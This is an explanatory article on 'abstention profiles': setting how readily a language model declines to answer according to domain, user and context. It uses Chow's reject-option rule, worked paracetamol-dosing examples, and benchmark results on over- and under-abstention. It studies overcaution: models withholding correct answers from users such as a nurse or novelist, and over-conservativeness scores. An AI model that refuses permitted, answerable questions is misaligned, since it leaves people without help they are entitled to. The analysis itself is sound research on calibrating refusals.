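# Adjusting when a language model declines to answer, by domain, user and context

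## What an abstention profile is

An abstention profile is a rule that sets how ready a language model should be to withhold an answer, given the subject of the question, the person asking and the situation. A model abstains when it withholds all or part of a requested answer, for example by replying "I don't know", refusing, or asking for information that the question left out. Most research on abstention has tried to make a model abstain well for all users alike. Profiles are based on the idea that what counts as abstaining well depends on who is asking and what the answer is for.

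A hospital nurse, a worried parent and a novelist might all ask a language model, "How much paracetamol can a six-year-old have?" The nurse has the child's chart open, knows the child's weight, and can check any figure against the ward's formulary in under a minute. The parent is asking at two in the morning with the bottle in hand, may not have looked at the concentration on the label, and will probably act on the first number that appears. The novelist is writing a scene in which a character gets the dose wrong, and nobody will take the medicine.

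Suppose the developer picks one level of caution for all three. If it is strict enough for the parent, the model refers the novelist to a pharmacist and tells the nurse, who is a healthcare professional, to consult one. If it is loose enough for the novelist, the parent may receive a figure that is little better than a guess. A level in between exposes the parent to more risk than she would accept, and the model still turns the novelist away some of the time. A different level of caution would solve only part of the nurse's problem, because she could also use a reply that gives the dose per kilogram, the interval and the daily maximum, with any doubtful figure marked as doubtful.

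### The grounds for abstaining

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024; published in the 2025 volume of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and groups the reasons for it into three kinds. The first concerns the query, which may be ambiguous or incomplete, ask for something no one could know, or come with insufficient or contradictory material. The second concerns the model's knowledge, and applies when the model is not confident enough in its answer or is likely to be wrong. The third concerns human values, and includes threats to safety, privacy and fairness as well as requests for the model's personal opinions.

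All of these can apply to the paracetamol question. The question is incomplete without the child's weight and the strength of the product. The model may have learned the dosing rule badly. And someone who asks instead what dose would do lasting damage might have bad intentions.

Wen and colleagues write the decision as a function r(x, y) of the question x and the draft answer y, where 1 means the system abstains fully and 0 means it returns the answer. The function uses three scores between 0 and 1: a(x) for how answerable the question is, c(x, y) for the model's confidence, and h for how well the question and answer fit human values. If any score is 0, r = 1, and if all three are 1, r = 0. Otherwise, a function M combines the scores. Wen and colleagues leave the choice of M to the system's designer, who might use a weighted average, a logical rule or a set of custom thresholds.

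Nearly every real question falls in between, so the decision to answer or abstain depends mostly on M, which has no separate term for the person asking. An abstention profile amounts to an M that also depends on domain, user and context.

The survey comes close to this idea in a two-sentence passage on what Wen and colleagues call personalised abstention. They write that users want different things, so no single setting fits everyone, and that a personalised mechanism would adjust a model's abstention to the user's profile, tolerance for conservative replies, interaction history and particular needs. The passage describes no system that does this, but the survey lists customising abstention to users' needs among its future directions. The passage also cites limited evidence about thresholds. In one of the cited studies, Wester and colleagues asked how people perceive different styles of denial,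 and participants generally preferred a style that diverts the conversation. This finding concerns the wording of a refusal and doesn't show whether people differ in how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Since the survey, no published system appears to have learned a whole profile from real users.

### One hundred questions

A numerical example makes the vocabulary for "how sure" easier to follow. Suppose a model drafts answers to 100 questions and gives each draft a probability of being correct. It gives 40 drafts a probability of 0.95, 20 drafts 0.8, 20 drafts 0.6 and 20 drafts 0.3. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated, which means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Then 38 of the 40 drafts at 0.95 are correct, as are 16 of the 20 at 0.8, 12 of the 20 at 0.6 and 6 of the 20 at 0.3.

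A threshold, written t, is the probability of being correct above which the model should answer. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of those answered questions that it answers wrongly. (The survey uses the complement, under the name reliable accuracy.) The invented model behaves as follows:

| Threshold t | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct drafts withheld |
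|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28 | 100% | 28% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 66 | 14 | 80% | 17.5% | 6 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 18 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40% | 5% | 34 |

Raising t from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents four wrong answers but also withholds sixteen right ones. The parent might gladly accept this, while the novelist would think it absurd. The right t depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

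Over-abstention means withholding answers that should have been given, and the table shows why the amount depends on the user. If a user's proper threshold is 0.5, a model set at 0.9 withholds 40 answers she should have had, 28 correct and 12 wrong. For a user whose proper threshold is 0.9, the same model does not over-abstain at all. The usual measure in the literature, the survey's over-conservativeness score, does not account for this difference. It is the share of questions labelled answerable on which the model abstained, and the labels are the same for every user. If all 100 questions are labelled answerable, the model set at 0.9 scores 60% for both users.

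Everything in the table also depends on the model being well calibrated. Suppose the model still gives the first 40 drafts a probability of 0.95 but gets only 30 of them right. A threshold of 0.9 still lets all 40 through, but selective risk is now 25% instead of 5%, so a quarter of the answers the parent receives are wrong despite her strict setting. Wen and colleagues report that neither the probabilities a model assigns to its own words nor the confidence it states in words is reliably well calibrated, and that stated confidence tends to be too high.

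### The form of the reply

A threshold decides whether the model gives the answer outright. It leaves open what the model does otherwise, and there are several possibilities.

In a full refusal, the model provides none of what the user asked for, though it may explain why. In a partial answer, it provides what it can support and leaves out the rest. For example, it might give the nurse the dosing interval but not the maximum dose for a child with liver disease. In a clarifying question, the model asks for the missing fact. In a hedged answer, it gives the requested figure but expresses doubt about it.

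The responses grouped under abstention differ more than the shared label suggests. A clarifying question often only delays the answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Any figure would then probably be wrong, however good the model's veterinary knowledge. Once the owner supplies the weight, the dose can be found by multiplication. A refusal would have been safe, but it would have needlessly left the owner without an answer.

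A hedged answer has the opposite weakness, because it still shows the figure. The novelist can use it as it stands, but the hedge protects the parent only if she heeds it. Some evidence suggests that people do notice hedges. The survey describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered users' confidence in a system and their acceptance of its replies. Lower acceptance on average is little reassurance when a single dose matters, so a cautious profile for medical questions from lay people would have reason to prefer asking a question or giving a partial answer.

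Most tests blur these distinctions. AbstentionBench counts clarifying questions, caveated answers and partial replies as abstention along with plain refusals, and a judging model marks each response yes or no. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model noticed a problem, but it doesn't measure whether the reply was useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to clarify after refusing, ran into this gap when an older benchmark lacked the annotations needed to score clarification, so it omits those scores. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same gap among the limits of its own method, noting that abstention outside the laboratory is rarely a yes-or-no matter. Systems that take actions have an even wider range of possible responses. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model to follow five stated levels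 of caution, includes restoring a database and handing the task to another model among the possible fallbacks.

### What a profile needs, and where harm fits

A working profile therefore has three components: an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, a threshold to compare it with, and a form of reply for when the estimate falls below the threshold. It helps to keep them separate because they depend on different facts. The estimate depends on the model and the question. If the nurse and the parent supply the same details, the answer is equally likely to be right for both, and a developer who made the model more cautious with parents by having it understate its confidence would be making it give them a false estimate. The threshold depends on how much an error or a non-answer would harm the person asking, and the form of reply depends on what that person can do next.

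Refusals on grounds of harm don't fit this account very well. Suppose the novelist next asks how much paracetamol would kill an adult without arousing suspicion. The model may be almost certain of the answer. A threshold allows only the answers most likely to be right, and correct instructions for poisoning are worse than incorrect ones, so raising t from 0.9 to 0.99 would screen out the less dangerous replies.

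When a model declines because the person asking might misuse the answer, the decision depends on how likely misuse is and how bad the result would be. The model's confidence in its pharmacology has no bearing on either. If the person would misuse a correct answer, that answer can be given a negative value. Then, as long as a wrong answer brings no benefit, answering is worse than declining at every probability of being correct, so there is no confidence threshold to set. Such refusals also raise the question of whether the user, the developer or the deployer (the organisation that builds a product on the model and sets its instructions) may relax them. A user's claim to be a nurse matters a good deal here, though it hardly matters for a question about an ordinary dose.

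Wen and colleagues similarly write that agreement with human values is hard to model as confidence. They say the same of answerability, but that claim seems weaker. If the dog's weight is missing from the question, any definite figure is unlikely to be right, so a good confidence estimate should be low. However, models often answer such questions as though nothing were missing.

### How unevenly models abstain

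AbstentionBench is the main evidence for that. Kirichenko and colleagues first released it in June 2025. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, leaving out safety refusals, which they treated separately. They grouped the questions into six kinds: those with no known answer, a false premise, an answer that has become outdated since training, a subjective answer, missing context, or unclear user intent. Their main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

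Recall was close to perfect on a set of questions with unknowable answers, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient. The same models could decline to predict the future and still pick a diagnosis for a patient they had been told nothing about. The MediQ questions are multiple choice, which may have made the models more likely to pick an answer, and the judging model agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap. Most of the gap was hidden in the averages. Mean recall was 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 32B, the best of the group.

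In May 2026, Pan and colleagues reported results for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3, on one dataset from each of the six kinds. Abstention rates were still uneven, but less so than before. GPT-5.2 abstained on 95.7% of the questions with unknown answers and 59.3% of those with false premises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 abstained on 55.6% and 66.7% of the false-premise questions. Rates were lowest on stale questions, at 35.7% for GPT-5.2 and 19.6% for Gemini 3, but these figures are hard to interpret. Kirichenko and colleagues had marked those questions unanswerable because the answers changed between October and December 2024. Unless Pan and colleagues relabelled them, a model with later training data may have learned the new answers.

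*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, always with an explicit option to abstain. Each question appeared in two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was present, abstention rates ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, a model from the same company. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. How often a model abstains therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it abstains on the right questions.

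Astra's 63.0% is not purely over-abstention, although Wilcox and colleagues score it that way. A model that cannot tell which option is correct is right to abstain, even when the correct one is on the list. Across both versions, Astra was right in 54% of the answers it gave, while no other model exceeded 38%. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed a sample, so some of the supposedly correct answers may be wrong.

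## Setting a threshold from the costs of errors and non-answers

The threshold depends on how much a right answer is worth to the user, how bad a wrong one is, and how bad it is to get no answer. The rule that connects these three values predates language models. Chow (1957), writing about machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) then described how errors and rejections trade off when a machine follows the best possible rule.

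### Deriving the rule

Let a correct answer be worth 1. A wrong answer costs L, the error penalty, and an abstention costs a. If a draft answer has probability p of being correct, the expected value of giving it is

p − (1 − p)L.

Abstaining is worth −a however good the draft is. The model should therefore answer when

p − (1 − p)L > −a.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L − a, so the threshold is

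t = (L − a)/(1 + L).

If abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold becomes t = L/(1 + L), which is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3 and 0.9 when L is 9. Penalizing abstention lowers the threshold, and once the abstention penalty a reaches L, the model should always answer.

In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) present Chow's rule with a separate cost for each outcome: w_c for a correct answer, w_r for a rejection and w_e for an error. The rule is to answer only when the probability of error is at most (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c). Setting w_c = −1, w_r = a and w_e = L turns this ratio into (1 + a)/(1 + L), which equals 1 − t. Adding the same amount to all three costs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ratio unchanged.

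For this reason, a reward for abstaining can produce the same behaviour as a penalty for errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which credits Chow for the classic approach, considers a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for an error, so L = t/(1 − t). A test that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as one that deducts 3 points for each error. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to understand. A model that would get 75% credit for abstaining should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

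When abstaining carries no penalty, the error penalty L is the number of right answers a user would give up to avoid one wrong answer. In the example of 100 questions, withholding the twenty drafts at 0.6 loses 1.5 right answers for each error avoided. Also withholding the twenty at 0.8 loses four for each additional error avoided, which a user should accept only if her L is above 4. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains the general result in Chow's 1970 paper, that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold (stated as a probability of error). Each further rejection therefore prevents fewer errors than the one before.

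### Users who check the answer

The formula so far assumes that every error does its full damage. A clinician who compares a dose with the formulary will catch many wrong answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose the user catches an error with probability v, and catching it costs k, mostly in time. The effective penalty is then

L′ = (1 − v)L + vk,

and L′ replaces L in the formula for t.

This example assumes a penalty of L = 20 for an uncaught error and k = 1 for a caught one. For a clinician who catches 90% of errors, the effective penalty is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the threshold is 2.9/3.9, or about 0.74. For a patient who catches 10%, the effective penalty is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1, and the threshold is 18.1/19.1, or about 0.95. All of these inputs are illustrative, not measured.

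| User | v | a | Effective penalty | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.74 |
| Patient | 0.1 | 0 | 18.1 | 0.95 |
| Patient with no other source of help | 0.1 | 5 | 18.1 | 0.69 |

With the 100 drafts from before, the clinician and the patient with nobody else to ask would each receive 60 answers. The other patient would receive only the 40 drafts at 0.95, which is just above the threshold of 0.948.

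The model is least cautious with this patient, even though the patient can hardly ever spot a mistake, because the patient loses 5 each time the model declines. On the twenty drafts at 0.8, answering yields 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, for a total of 16 − 4 × 18.1 = −56.4. That is a bad result, but better than the −100 from withholding all twenty.

However, the result depends heavily on a, which the developer can partly control. A bare refusal may leave the patient with nothing, while a reply that asks for the child's weight or gives the number of a poisons helpline leaves her better off. If a better non-answer reduces a from 5 to 1, her threshold rises to about 0.90. The developer can therefore improve the non-answer instead of letting more doubtful answers through. The developer can also change v. If the model shows its calculation and the patient can then catch half the errors, her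 threshold (with a = 0) falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

The formula for L′ charges k only when the user catches an error. A careful clinician has to check the right answers as well. If she spends c on checking every answer, the value of answering falls by c whether the draft is right or wrong, and the threshold becomes

t = ((1 − v)L + c − a)/(1 + (1 − v)L).

With v = 0.9, L = 20 and a = 0, a check that costs 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.70. A check that costs 1, as much as a correct answer is worth, raises the threshold to 1, and the model gains nothing by answering. Checking can take milliseconds for trivia and hours for formal proofs, according to *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025).

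A single v also doesn't show which errors the user catches. A clinician will probably notice a dose ten times too high more often than one that is 20% too high. If so, the errors she misses are milder than average, and the formula overstates her effective penalty. The patient may be no more likely to notice the larger error than the smaller one.

### Where the penalty comes from

Mohamadi and colleagues, who train models at different penalties, suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help. If abstaining carries no penalty, these give thresholds of about 0.99 and 0.5. They offer the penalties as examples and do not derive them from data. They intend the penalty to cover the consequences of an error and the cost of verification, so it is unclear how much checking the 100 already assumes. If 100 is the penalty for an uncaught error, a clinician who catches 90% of errors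 at a cost of 1 would lower the threshold to 0.92.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that any one number could be right. They describe the usefulness of a response as "context specific and subjective", and note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behavior, only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. In the terms used here, this ranking means that a is less than L and that abstaining is worth less than a correct answer. Any threshold between 0 and 1 satisfies those conditions.

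Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the model doesn't have to judge how serious an error would be. This makes a test fair, but in a product someone still has to choose the confidence threshold, and they acknowledge that users rarely specify one in real prompts.

Earlier work on classifiers had the same difficulty. Guan and colleagues write that error costs depend on the application and are usually unknown, and *MOBA* (2019), which also concerns classifiers that can abstain, makes a similar point. To compare two methods, Guan and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of costs for each of three cost models. The cost of missing a positive case, for example, ranged from 0 to 50 in some models and from 0 to 100 in another. Drawing costs at random is a sensible way to test whether a method works under many conditions, but it doesn't help a hospital choose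 its own penalty.

The costs seem easiest to measure in customer service, because a company can express most of them in money, but its accounts leave out losses that fall on customers. Suppose a correct automated reply saves the company £5 of staff time, a wrong one costs it £40 in refunds and repeat calls, and passing the customer to a person neither saves nor costs it anything. Dividing by the £5 saving gives L = 8, a = 0 and t = 0.89. If a wrong reply also costs the customer £100 that nobody refunds, including that loss raises L to 28 and t to 0.97. A deployer that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a less cautious threshold than its customers would want.

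In law, much depends on v. A made-up case citation does little harm if the lawyer looks it up before filing and a great deal if she doesn't, so a measured average might reflect lawyers' habits more than the seriousness of the error.

Medicine also requires comparing different kinds of harm. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, observe that a cost for rejecting is hard to define when errors and rejections have costs in different physical units. To calculate L and a for the paracetamol question, a hospital would have to weigh liver damage against a night of untreated fever and minutes of a nurse's time. Health economists have ways of putting such outcomes on one scale, but someone must still estimate how often a wrong answer leads to each outcome.

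### How much a wrong penalty matters

Any estimate of L will be rough, so the table shows what happens when it is off by a factor of two. The table assumes that abstaining carries no penalty.

| True penalty L | t if the designer uses half of L | Correct t | t if the designer uses twice L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

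Doubling or halving the penalty L moves the threshold by about 0.17 at L = 1 and by 0.01 or less at L = 100. Precision in setting the penalty still matters in dangerous domains, because halving L from 100 raises the highest tolerated probability of error from about 1% to 2%. A developer would also struggle to confirm that the model's confidence distinguishes these two rates. In 100 graded answers, they would produce on average one and two errors respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

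The effect of a mistaken threshold depends on how many drafts fall between it and the correct one. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the related point that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of the threshold a probability falls on. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the model's probability of being right is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

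In the example of the 100 drafts, a smaller change in t can cause a larger loss. Suppose the true penalty is 1 and the designer uses 2. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the model withholds the twenty drafts at 0.6, which were worth 12 − 8 = 4 in total. Now suppose the true penalty is 10 and the designer uses 20. The threshold rises only from 0.909 to 0.952, but it is now above the forty drafts at 0.95, so the model stops answering altogether. Those drafts were worth 38 − 2 × 10 = 18.

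A designer with a rough estimate of L could therefore run the model on a sample of real questions and compare the results with L set to half and to twice the estimate. If few draft answers switch between being given and being withheld, refining the estimate further would be of little use.

### One penalty for a whole domain

A profile that assigns one penalty to each domain treats all questions in that domain as equally risky. In medicine, a wrong answer about how much of a drug to give a child could do far more harm than a wrong answer about what "twice daily" on the label means. The cost of abstaining varies too, since a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning loses more from a non-answer than one who is reading ahead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), reports that researchers usually assume the cost of rejection is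 constant, although it may vary in reality. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) instead writes the cost as c(x), a function of the input x, but a developer who adopts that notation still has to supply a value for every question.

Domain labels are uncertain as well. Either a parent or a novelist could ask, "How much paracetamol can a six-year-old have?" Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that the question is medical, with a penalty of 100, and a 90% chance that it is for a story, with a penalty of 1. If the draft answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, the system should average the penalties, which gives 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 and a threshold of 0.92. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is far too low. Even a small chance that the question is dangerous requires nearly as much caution as the dangerous case. The model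 will therefore be too cautious with the novelist unless she makes her purpose clear. Asking her would often be better than applying either threshold.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose nine out of ten wrong doses are slightly off and carry a penalty of 2, while the tenth is dangerously high and carries a penalty of 200. The average penalty is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8, which gives a threshold of 0.96. For another question, the model might be unsure only about how to round the figure, so any error would be mild, with a penalty of 2 and a threshold of 0.67. The probability of being correct can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't reflect how the answer might be wrong. The general form of the rule in Franc and colleagues assigns a loss to each combination of prediction and truth. The system makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss, and abstains if even that loss exceeds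 the loss assigned to abstaining. A language model using this rule would need to estimate how likely each kind of mistake is, which most confidence scores don't provide.

The rule is even harder to apply to long answers. Suppose a reply contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct. The chance that the whole reply is correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A threshold of 0.9 for the whole reply would block it, though every claim would pass on its own. Judging each claim separately seems more sensible, and it allows the model to give a partial answer. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a precedent in classifiers that attach several labels to one item. Such a classifier can apply a separate rejection rule to each label, dropping the doubtful labels and keeping the rest. It rejects the item completely only if it drops every label.

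Claims in a text are harder to separate than labels, though. If the model is confident about a dose but doubtful about the accompanying warning, removing the warning makes the remaining text more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues avoid such complications in their theory by treating each response as either valid or an error, and they describe their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining as deliberately simple.

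### Setting a target instead

When nobody can supply the costs, a designer can set a target for accuracy or coverage instead. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes two established methods. The designer can set a minimum accuracy for the answers given and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and maximise accuracy. Franc and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as explicit costs. The system answers when the expected loss is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. At exactly the cut-off, it may have to choose at random.

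A target error rate therefore implies a penalty for errors, even if the designer never states one. Suppose the invented model's designer wants no more than 10% of its answers to be wrong. The model can then answer the forty drafts at 0.95 and the twenty at 0.8, with 6 errors in 60 answers. Some of these answers have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the safer ones keep the average down. A penalty between 1.5 and 4 would lead to the same choice, accepting the drafts at 0.8 and rejecting those at 0.6. If the target were 7%, the model would answer only about six of the twenty drafts at 0.8, chosen at random, so two people with equally uncertain questions could get different treatment.

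The implied trade-off also changes with the mix of questions. If the forty easy questions disappear, the drafts at 0.8 no longer meet the 10% target and the model must withhold all of them, even though neither those questions nor the people asking them have changed. A threshold based on L would stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer even a rough estimate of L for a profile that must serve users with very different questions.

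Targets for the whole system can also concentrate abstention in one group. Guan and colleagues tested a method that limited the overall share of rejected cases and weighted both kinds of error equally. On an abalone dataset with 335 examples of one class and 3,842 of the other, it rejected 73% of the rare class and 27% of the common one under a 30% limit. Their own method set a separate limit for each class and rejected 28% and 29%. A language model with an overall coverage target could similarly keep answering common questions while withholding most of its answers in a small domain such as children's medicine. Separate limits for each domain would prevent this, and a deployer could set them according to how many withheld questions its staff can handle.

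## Learning how much caution a user wants

A developer can only guess how much a wrong answer or a non-answer would harm a particular user. The user usually knows more about these harms, though she may never have quantified them. She can choose a setting or answer questions about trade-offs. If she does neither, the system can infer how much caution she wants from actions such as asking again, overriding a refusal or rating an answer.

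### Settings, questions and behaviour

A setting takes the least effort from the user. She moves a control between "cautious" and "bold" in a few seconds, and she can see and change her choice. But the labels have no units, so the parent with the bottle of paracetamol may pick "cautious" to avoid wrong doses without realising how many correct answers she will lose. At a threshold of 0.9, the invented model from the earlier example withholds 34 of its 72 correct drafts. She will probably also set the control once, with one kind of question in mind, and leave it unchanged when she asks about something else, such as train times.

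The control would be more informative if the product displayed a forecast next to the 0.7 mark. It could show that out of 100 questions, the model would answer 60, get about 6 of those wrong and withhold about 18 correct answers. The forecast is only as accurate as the model's calibration, and it describes an average batch of questions, which may differ from the user's own.

Asking users about trade-offs is a more direct way to find the threshold, but it delays what they came to do by a few minutes, and the errors they are asked about are hypothetical. A person who says she would accept an answer with a 70% chance of being right may feel differently when the answer is about her own child.

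A user's behaviour reflects real stakes and takes none of her time to collect, but it is hard to interpret. If she rephrases her question after the model declines, she may want any answer at all, she may think the model misunderstood, or she may have noticed that her first question was unclear. An override is a little more informative. If the refusal said "I have an answer, but it is only about 60% likely to be right" and she clicked "show me anyway", then her threshold for that question, the lowest probability of being right at which she wants an answer, is at most 0.6. Without the percentage, the click shows only that she wanted an answer. Ratings come from a minority of users and contain a bias that can push the learned threshold to zero.

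### Finding a threshold with five questions

Suppose the system asks, "If an answer had a 50% chance of being right, would you rather see it or get 'I don't know'?" A user who wants to see it has a threshold of at most 0.5, and a user who doesn't has a higher one. The next question uses the midpoint of the range that remains. A parent whose threshold is 0.9 would reply as follows:

| Question | Chance of being right | Wants the answer? | Threshold lies between |
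|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | No | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | No | 0.875 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | Yes | 0.875 and 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.90625 | Yes | 0.875 and 0.90625 |

Each reply halves the interval, so five consistent replies locate the threshold within 1/32, or about 0.03.

The procedure finds t without separating the error penalty from the harm of a non-answer, because the parent weighs both when she replies. Her replies therefore go out of date when the non-answer changes. For the patient with no other source of help, a better non-answer raised the threshold from 0.69 to 0.90. The question should therefore show the reply that the product would give in place of an answer, rather than a bare "I don't know".

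An interval of 1/32 is also much less precise at the cautious end. If abstaining carries no penalty, thresholds between 0.5 and 0.53 correspond to error penalties between 1 and 1.13, while the parent's final interval covers penalties from 7 to 9.7. A user who replies "no" five times could have any penalty above 31. For dangerous subjects, halving the range of penalties on a logarithmic scale would be better. Starting from a range of 1 to 1,024, the first question would test a penalty of 32, and five replies would narrow the penalty to within a factor of about 1.24. But a cautious user would have to judge a 97% chance of a correct answer and then a chance of about 99.5%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference.

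Real replies are noisier than the table suggests. Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about two users in five end up in the wrong interval. An early mistake does the most damage. If the parent says "yes" to the first question by mistake and answers the rest truthfully, the procedure settles between 0.47 and 0.5. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises the chance of five correct results to about 87%, but she then has to answer fifteen questions, and someone who has misunderstood a question will misunderstand it every time. Keeping every threshold as a candidate takes fewer questions. Each reply multiplies the weight of the thresholds that agree with it by 0.9 and the weight of the others by 0.1, so later replies can undo an early mistake.

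Slips near the true threshold matter less, since the user is almost indifferent there. Misunderstanding of probabilities is a worse source of noise. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, note that people, even experts, often misread numerical statements of uncertainty. Words aren't obviously safer than numbers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". If a system put its trade-off questions in words, swapping one near-synonym for another could produce quite different thresholds for the same person.

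The threshold itself also changes. The parent may give one set of replies on a quiet afternoon and another at two in the morning, and both may be accurate. Asking more questions won't remove this variation, which is a reason to ask about a particular kind of situation instead of about answers in general.

### Starting with a new user

Before a new user has replied to anything, the best available estimate of how much caution they want is the average for people in a similar position, such as staff on the same ward or users of the same homework app. This should be an average of penalties rather than thresholds, for the same reason as when the domain is uncertain.

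As evidence about the individual arrives, the estimate can move towards her. Let G be the group's mean penalty, let n be the number of separate readings of her own penalty (from replies or informative overrides), and let x be their mean. A standard estimate is

L = (mG + nx)/(m + n),

where m is the variance of the noise in a single reading divided by the variance of true penalties within the group. Noisy readings or a group of very similar people make m large, and the estimate then leaves the average slowly. Take G = 10 and m = 4, and a user whose readings average 2. The penalty starts at 10, falls to 6 after four readings and reaches 4 after twelve. The corresponding thresholds are 0.91, 0.86 and 0.80, while her own readings alone would give 0.67.

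Work on deferral, in which a system passes hard cases to a human expert, has tested the same idea on experts' abilities. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) starts from a rule close to the ones above, under which the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as it is. The expert's ability therefore serves as the threshold, which varies between experts. Earlier systems learned the abilities of particular experts and needed retraining when a new doctor came on shift.

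Tailor and colleagues tried two ways of adapting a system to a new expert. In one, they trained the system on the average expert and then adjusted it with a small set of the new expert's past decisions. In the other, a neural network turned those decisions into a summary of the expert, and one version gave more weight to past cases that resembled the current one. Each set held 50 decisions when the task was classifying traffic signs or everyday images, and 140 when it was classifying skin lesions. They trained with ten simulated experts, then replaced five with new ones for the test. Adapting to the individual beat the average-expert system most clearly when the experts had different specialities, and the advantage shrank as they became more alike.

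Something similar is probably true of tolerance for error. If everyone on a ward wants roughly the same threshold, learning a separate one for each nurse would help little. Similar cases should count for more here too, so a nurse's replies about drug doses should have more weight on the next drug question than her replies about rota software.

When Tailor and colleagues gave the second kind of system no past decisions, it handled nearly 99% of cases itself instead of deferring to the expert. They consider this safe because there is no evidence that an unknown expert is reliable. Copying this behavior in an abstention system would be dangerous, because the system would answer almost everything a new user asked. Such a system needs the group average as an explicit fallback.

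Fifty decisions is a lot to ask of a user who wants one answer. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the burden by having a model generate synthetic labels for each expert from a few real decisions, and reports accuracy close to that of a system trained on true labels. Someone can check a prediction about which lesions a doctor would misjudge, but synthetic replies about how much risk a parent accepts would be guesses on her behalf, and she could not easily notice if they were wrong.

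### Learning from outcomes

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) come closer to a working profile in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, because they tested their method on real people. For each question, their tool, Modiste, either shows a person some form of help, such as a language model's answer, or leaves her to decide alone. Hiding a model's answer from someone who does better without it is a kind of abstention. The better of Modiste's two versions finds the earlier questions most similar to the new one, averages the person's error rate on them under each form of help, and picks the form with the lowest rate. It also favours forms it has seldom tried, so that it keeps learning.

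Of the eighty participants, thirty classified 100 images each, and fifty answered 60 multiple-choice questions on computer science, US foreign policy, biology and elementary mathematics. On the images, this version led to fewer errors over the last ten trials than any alternative, including a fixed policy set by majority vote of ten other people's learned policies. On the multiple-choice questions, Modiste users beat people working alone but did no better than people who always saw the language model's answer. Most participants did better with the model, so there was little to personalise.

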